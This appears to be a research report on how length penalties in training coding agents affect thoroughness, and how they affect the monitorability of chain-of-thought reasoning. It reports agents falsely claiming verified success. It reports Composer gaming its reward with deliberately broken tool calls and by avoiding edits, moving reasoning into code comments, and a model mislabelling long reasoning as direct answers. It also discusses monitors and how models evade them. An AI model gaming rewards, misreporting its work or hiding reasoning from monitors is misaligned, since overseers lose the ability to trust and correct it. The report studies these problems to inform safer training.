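Testing increased in *CodeMidas* (2026), which also used a pass-or-fail reward but allowed up to 500 turns and about 516,000 tokens. The number of different checking commands the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 during training, and the solve rate on a separate set of tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. Among runs on the same task at the same point in training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own check succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6).

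The contrast is consistent with tight limits discouraging testing, but the two projects also used different models and tasks. A developer who sees testing decline after adding a penalty therefore needs a matching run without one to tell whether the penalty caused the decline.

### Stopping early and false claims of success

The evidence on stopping early consists mostly of observations. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes "context anxiety" in Anthropic's model, which took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be near the end of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This happened even with plenty of room left, because the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition's most effective fix was to enable a window of 1 million tokens but use only 200,000. The company gives no figures for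 how often the problem occurred or how much the fix helped.

Agents also declare success on unfinished work. In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

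*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a manual review of 45 command-line tasks that an agent running Kimi K3 had failed. In every closing report, the agent claimed to have verified each requirement. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than its own work. False reports like these don't necessarily result from a length penalty, because an agent can test extensively and still test the wrong thing.

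The one measured case of harm from pressure to be brief came from an instruction, not from training. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and normally no more than 100 in its final response. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, two models scored 3% lower on one of them, and it withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort level from high to medium in March to reduce waiting, then reversed the change when users said the agent seemed less intelligent.

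The closest evidence on whether trained length penalties make agents stop early is indirect. Applying the penalty to failed runs can make quick failures score better than slow ones, and FrogNano's developers found that the agent had submitted a few patches while acknowledging they were incomplete.

### Work that the penalty doesn't count

Length penalties usually exclude some text. The one in *FrogNano* ignores tool output, so an agent could print long results with a tool instead of writing them. Ruan and colleagues exempt the final turn, so an agent could save its longest response for the end. Neither exemption is evidence that agents do this.

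Cursor has documented similar behavior with other parts of the reward. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the training data comes from real users, whose reactions to the model's work become the reward. Cursor can release an updated model as often as every five hours. Two problems appeared:

- Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.
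- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

Neither problem involved a length penalty, but a length penalty could cause the same kind of problem. If it penalizes thinking tokens more heavily than tool-call tokens, an agent can lower its penalty by moving its reasoning into code comments. Composer 2 did start doing this during training, but we can't tell whether the length penalty encouraged it without knowing how heavily Cursor weighted each type of token.

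### Shorter runs that did no harm

Shorter runs often come with better work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training reduced the median run from 150 steps to 98 on the coding test DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. On both tests, the trained model also solved tasks that the original model had failed.

On ProgramBench, where the agent has to build entire programs, the agent in *CodeMidas* went from an average of 155 turns to 123, even though it read and searched more before its first edit. The share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Jackson and colleagues report that an updated version of Composer 1.5 responded 10.3% faster, and that users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

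Fewer signs of self-correction can be harmless too. In one training run from *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the number of turns fell by 11% and self-correcting phrases fell by 59%. A judge model still rated the trained agent better in 22 of 30 comparisons, because the original agent often got stuck in loops of malformed tool calls. In another training run, turns rose by 32% and self-correcting phrases by 81%, and the training reward eventually fell from 0.51 to 0.14 as most of the agent's attempts timed out.

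*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* shows that two ways of shortening an agent's training runs can have opposite effects on its solve rate. The agent received hints during training but not in the tests. Hints that explained how a type of repair works shortened training runs by 14.5%, and the average solve rate across three tests was 38.3%, compared with 35.3% after training without hints. Hints that nearly gave away the answer shortened runs by 40.8%, but the solve rate was only 32.7%. With those hints, the agent skipped the work of finding the faulty code during training, then had to do it alone in the tests.

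These examples show that a shorter run can be better, but none of them compares training with and without a length penalty, so they aren't evidence that such penalties are safe.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The next table sets the remedies against the failures and gives the state of the evidence.

| Failure | Evidence | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Mostly reported, with little on trained penalties | Exempt failed runs from the penalty | A stuck agent has no reason to stop |
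| Dropping checks | Fewer turns and lower success measured in the code judge | Reward useful checks, run tests automatically, or suspend the penalty in phases | Each needs extra tests or extra tuning |
| Guessing | Measured in the shopping model | Apply the penalty only to good answers, and reward evidence | The quality measure may itself be easy to satisfy |
| Gaming the count | Reported for other rewards, not for length | Count everything that costs money or time, and monitor the rest | Some costs are hard to measure |

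Quality gates discourage guessing because a short, bad answer can no longer score higher than a long, good one. They do less to keep an agent thorough, since a gate can't detect a skipped check if the answer passes without it. Easing the penalty on hard tasks doesn't fully solve the problem either, as the search agent's loss on BrowseComp-Plus showed.

The most direct way to preserve checks is to reward the ones that find faults. Mohsin and colleagues trained an agent to write both a patch and a test for it. The training program collected incorrect versions of the patch and rewarded the test for rejecting them. It also deducted reward if the test accepted a wrong patch. A correct patch earned 3 points, and the other terms together could vary by at most 2.6, so a wrong patch could never outscore a correct one, even with a good test.

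On a fixed collection of patches, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 73.0% before this stage of training. Rewarding correct patches alone produced about a third of that gain. The solve rate on 270 held-out issues also rose, from 35.2% to 43.0%. In the worked example, an average bonus of just over 0.01 per run would make the check worth keeping. Rewarding the number of test runs would be simpler, but an agent could collect that reward by running tests that never fail.

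Another option is to run tests automatically instead of letting the agent decide whether to run them. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* found that having the patch-preparation tool run related tests and report failures raised the solve rate by 6.3% relative to the same agent without the change. If the length penalty doesn't count tool output, an automatic test adds almost nothing to the penalized length unless it finds a problem.

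Developers can also base the reward on a wider range of tests. In the benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent builds on its own code over several steps, and most steps are graded partly on whether earlier features still work. A reward that included such tests would give an agent a reason to check that it hasn't broken anything.

Phases without a penalty let useful checks return, but only if those checks increase the reward. Arbiter was rewarded for inputs that broke programs, so running experiments could increase its reward when the penalty was off. An agent graded by only a few tests might stay brief even then.

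Average length is a poor warning sign of corner-cutting. In the code judge's training, length fell steadily both while results improved and while they declined. The number of turns is more informative, but an agent can also reduce it by making several calls at once, so counting test runs directly is better. That count needs to be separate for easy and hard tasks, because a concave penalty gives the agent the most incentive to skip checks in short runs.

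## Does pressure to be brief make an agent's reasoning harder to check?

Pressure to be brief probably makes an agent's reasoning a little harder to check. In the most direct experiment, a length penalty cut a model's written reasoning by about two thirds, and a judge model rated the shorter reasoning as slightly less complete and understandable. That model answered exam questions without tools, so the result may not apply to agents. Reasoning can also get shorter without any penalty, because stronger models can work out more without writing it down.

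### Why overseers read the reasoning

An agent's actions don't always reveal its purpose. If an agent deletes a failing test, the test may be out of date, or the agent may be covering up a bug it couldn't fix. The edit looks the same either way, but the reasoning text before it may show why the agent made it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically monitor an AI agent with another agent that reviews both its actions and its reasoning text.

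*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it catches by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The finding about length comes from comparing different effort levels, though, so it doesn't show what happens when training makes a model briefer.

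In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A length penalty could make this monitoring harder by leading the model to leave out steps, shorten them into private notation, or write them somewhere the penalty is lower. In the extreme case, the reasoning disappears, as it did in the shopping model RecGPT-Mobile-V2.

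### A direct test of shortened reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on science questions with a length penalty that applied only when all eight answers in a group were correct. The penalty was zero up to the group's median length, then rose linearly to 1 for the longest answer. With a median of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 2,000, for example, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens would receive a reward of 0.5 and the longest would receive 0.

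A judge model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer) and on legibility (whether a person can follow it). The score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a high score requires doing well on both.

| Test | Before | After 100 updates | After 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
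| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell on all three tests but stayed high. They fell at least as much in the first 100 updates as in the next 100, so there was no sign of an early phase in which the penalty removed only waste.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, let the model continue from each, and looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the original answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the average reasoning shrank from 70.8 sentences to 24.1, but the share of answers with at least one such passage fell only from 41.9% to 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. These passages also became slightly less frequent in the reasoning, falling from 29.0% to 26.4%. If the penalty had removed only padding, they should have become more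 frequent.

Further training that rewards reasoning for making the model's own output easier to predict recovered part of the loss. For example, if the model would give a one-token answer with probability 0.8 after its own reasoning, but with an average probability of 0.4 across all the reasoning it wrote for that question, the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. On GPQA-Diamond, one version of this training recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost score and kept 72.5% of the savings. Rewarding longer reasoning was competitive in this experiment, which suggests that much of the information was missing because the reasoning was shorter.

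The experiment has no control run with the same training but no length penalty, so reinforcement learning on science questions may account for part of the decline. The ratings measure how complete and readable the reasoning looks, not whether a monitor would catch an agent doing something wrong.

Shortening reasoning can cause problems that readability ratings miss. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of compressing reasoning and found that they often made models less safe, more likely to make up facts or less reliable across languages. A training method designed to avoid these problems shortened reasoning by 19.3% and reduced trustworthiness much less.

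### Composer 2's reasoning in code comments

During training, Composer 2 began to leave long chains of thought in code comments and to use only the terminal tool. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't attribute either behavior to the length penalty.

The penalty could have encouraged the comments if Cursor weighted thinking tokens more heavily than tool-call tokens, but it hasn't published the weights. The model could also have learned to write them for other reasons, such as successful runs that happened to contain long comments.

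There is better evidence that models move their reasoning when a reward favors one place over another. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) examines models that can either write out their thinking first or answer directly. Some developers train these models with a higher reward for correct direct answers, classifying an answer as direct by its first token. One such model, AutoThink, learned to begin with the token for a direct answer and then reason at length. After its first stage of training, its "direct" answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers in thinking mode. AutoThink's reward was a bonus for the type of answer, not a penalty on length, but a length penalty with unequal weights creates the same kind of incentive.

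A monitor that reads the agent's edits can still see reasoning written in code comments, and so can the developer who reviews the patch. The harm is mostly clutter, unless the monitor reads only the thinking section and so misses that reasoning.

### Stronger models write less down

A model may need less written reasoning because its pretraining was better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning looks like. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved with lower perplexity in the base model (better prediction of text before any later training) and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control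 over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

AISI measured the first ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside safety researchers had already suspected that the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

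*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to models that can do more without written reasoning. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times and so allows more computation for each token written.

Private notation can also develop without a length penalty. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that Bronson Schoen of the safety organization Apollo Research read the raw reasoning of advanced models and found that words such as "craft", "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common during training. Schoen estimates that these words kept something close to their normal meaning only about a third of the time. Schoen's explanation is that training doesn't push models to reason in standard English, and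 that they develop shorthand in the spare room they have. If that is right, reasoning can become unreadable even when models have room to reason at length.

These findings make it risky to blame a length penalty whenever a new model writes less than its predecessor. But better pretraining could also make a length penalty more effective at removing reasoning. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a linear penalty to a model with only 1 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, its answers shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%, so the model evidently needed some of the missing text. A stronger model that can solve the same problems without writing out the steps would lose no accuracy by omitting them, so the correctness reward would not preserve them and the same penalty could remove more of the reasoning.

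The paper's alternative is to move some of the reasoning into the model's internal states. This saves tokens without the same loss of accuracy, but it also removes text a monitor would read.

Shorter reasoning may also be easier for a model to control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and less often when they reasoned for longer. AISI later found that recent models are better at controlling their reasoning and at getting past monitors when instructed to, though they still have difficulty omitting specified content when their reasoning is very long. No study seems to have tested whether a length penalty increases this control.

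### Short reasoning can be easier to check

A person can read 24 sentences more carefully than 71, and a monitoring model costs less to run on the shorter text. Long reasoning can also mislead a monitor if the model's answer is already fixed and the remaining steps only look like deliberation.

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) measured this kind of padding by interrupting a model after each step and asking for its answer. They counted every step after the model could first answer correctly as padding. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that detects padding from a model's internal activity.

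They then trained a model on programming problems with a linear penalty of 0.000025 per character, so 12,000 characters reduce the reward by 0.30. The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a method that gives no reward to runs the classifier flags.

| Training | Characters of reasoning | Answers flagged as padded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 12,382 | 26.7% | 21.4% |
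| Linear penalty | 11,349 | 37.4% | 22.9% |
| Padding filter | 11,875 | 7.6% | 18.3% |

With 131 problems, the rise from 26.7% to 37.4% could be due to chance. But the penalty didn't solve the padding problem, and a separate judge found no real difference in padding between the first two models. The filter removed most of the padding while shortening the reasoning by only 4%. Parekh and Goyal found that accuracy peaked higher during training with the filter, but the final model solved about four fewer problems than the one trained the ordinary way.

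*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports results more favorable to length penalties early in training, when shorter answers were more often correct and a model could become both briefer and more accurate. This link weakened as training went on, and continued pressure moved the model from removing redundant reasoning toward thinking too little. A penalty that stops at the right time might therefore remove text that a monitor doesn't need, though the paper measured accuracy, not readability.

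Longer reasoning isn't necessarily easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained another model on harmful requests and had a monitor predict from partial reasoning whether the final response would be safe. On one test, HarmBench, the original model's reasoning averaged 482 tokens, and the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones) was 63.8%. Rewarding longer reasoning raised the average length to 499 tokens, almost the limit of 500, and the monitor's accuracy fell to 58.6%. When training rewarded informative reasoning instead, the average length fell to 429 tokens and the monitor's accuracy rose to 74.6%.

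### The weights decide where the model writes

None of these experiments varied the shape of the penalty. Anwar and colleagues used a linear penalty above a free allowance, and the other two controlled tests used linear penalties with no allowance. A concave penalty like Composer 2's should put the most pressure on reasoning in short runs. The penalty depends only on the total for a run, so it doesn't matter where in the run the agent cuts its reasoning. If this pressure does make reasoning harder to check, the effect would be greatest on quick tasks, which can still include harmful actions.

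Whatever the shape of the penalty curve, the agent is penalized least for writing where tokens have the lowest weight, because each extra token adds its weight times the slope of the curve to the penalty. Suppose thinking tokens have a weight of 1 and tool-call tokens a weight of 0.5. A plan of 300 tokens then adds 300 to the penalized length if the agent writes it as thinking, but only 150 if it writes it as a code comment in a tool call. The comment has the smaller penalty in a run of any length, and the curve only changes how much reward the agent gains by moving the plan there.

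| Where the reasoning goes | Who can read it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking section | A monitor with access to it | Users often can't see it |
| Code comments | Anyone who reads the patch | They clutter the code |
| Final message | The user | It comes after the agent has acted |
| Nowhere | Nobody | Only the actions are left to check |

If a length penalty gives all text the same weight, the agent gains nothing by moving its reasoning from one kind of text to another, but it can still reduce the penalty by leaving reasoning out. A lower weight on thinking makes the reasoning more likely to stay where a monitor looks for it, but it also does less to discourage overthinking. A developer could also penalize only tool calls and turns. The agent would then have a reason to take fewer actions but no direct reason to explain them less, although it could write at great length in each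 turn and raise the cost of running it.

When a bad habit appears, Cursor adds a reward to correct it, which can stop an agent from filling code comments with reasoning. But the added reward doesn't determine where the reasoning goes instead, and Cursor hasn't reported whether the reasoning returned to the thinking section.

OpenAI has a policy of not applying optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its most advanced models. A penalty on thinking tokens is arguably such pressure, even though it depends on the amount of reasoning rather than its content. A developer strictly following a similar policy would have to give thinking tokens zero weight and control length through the other terms.
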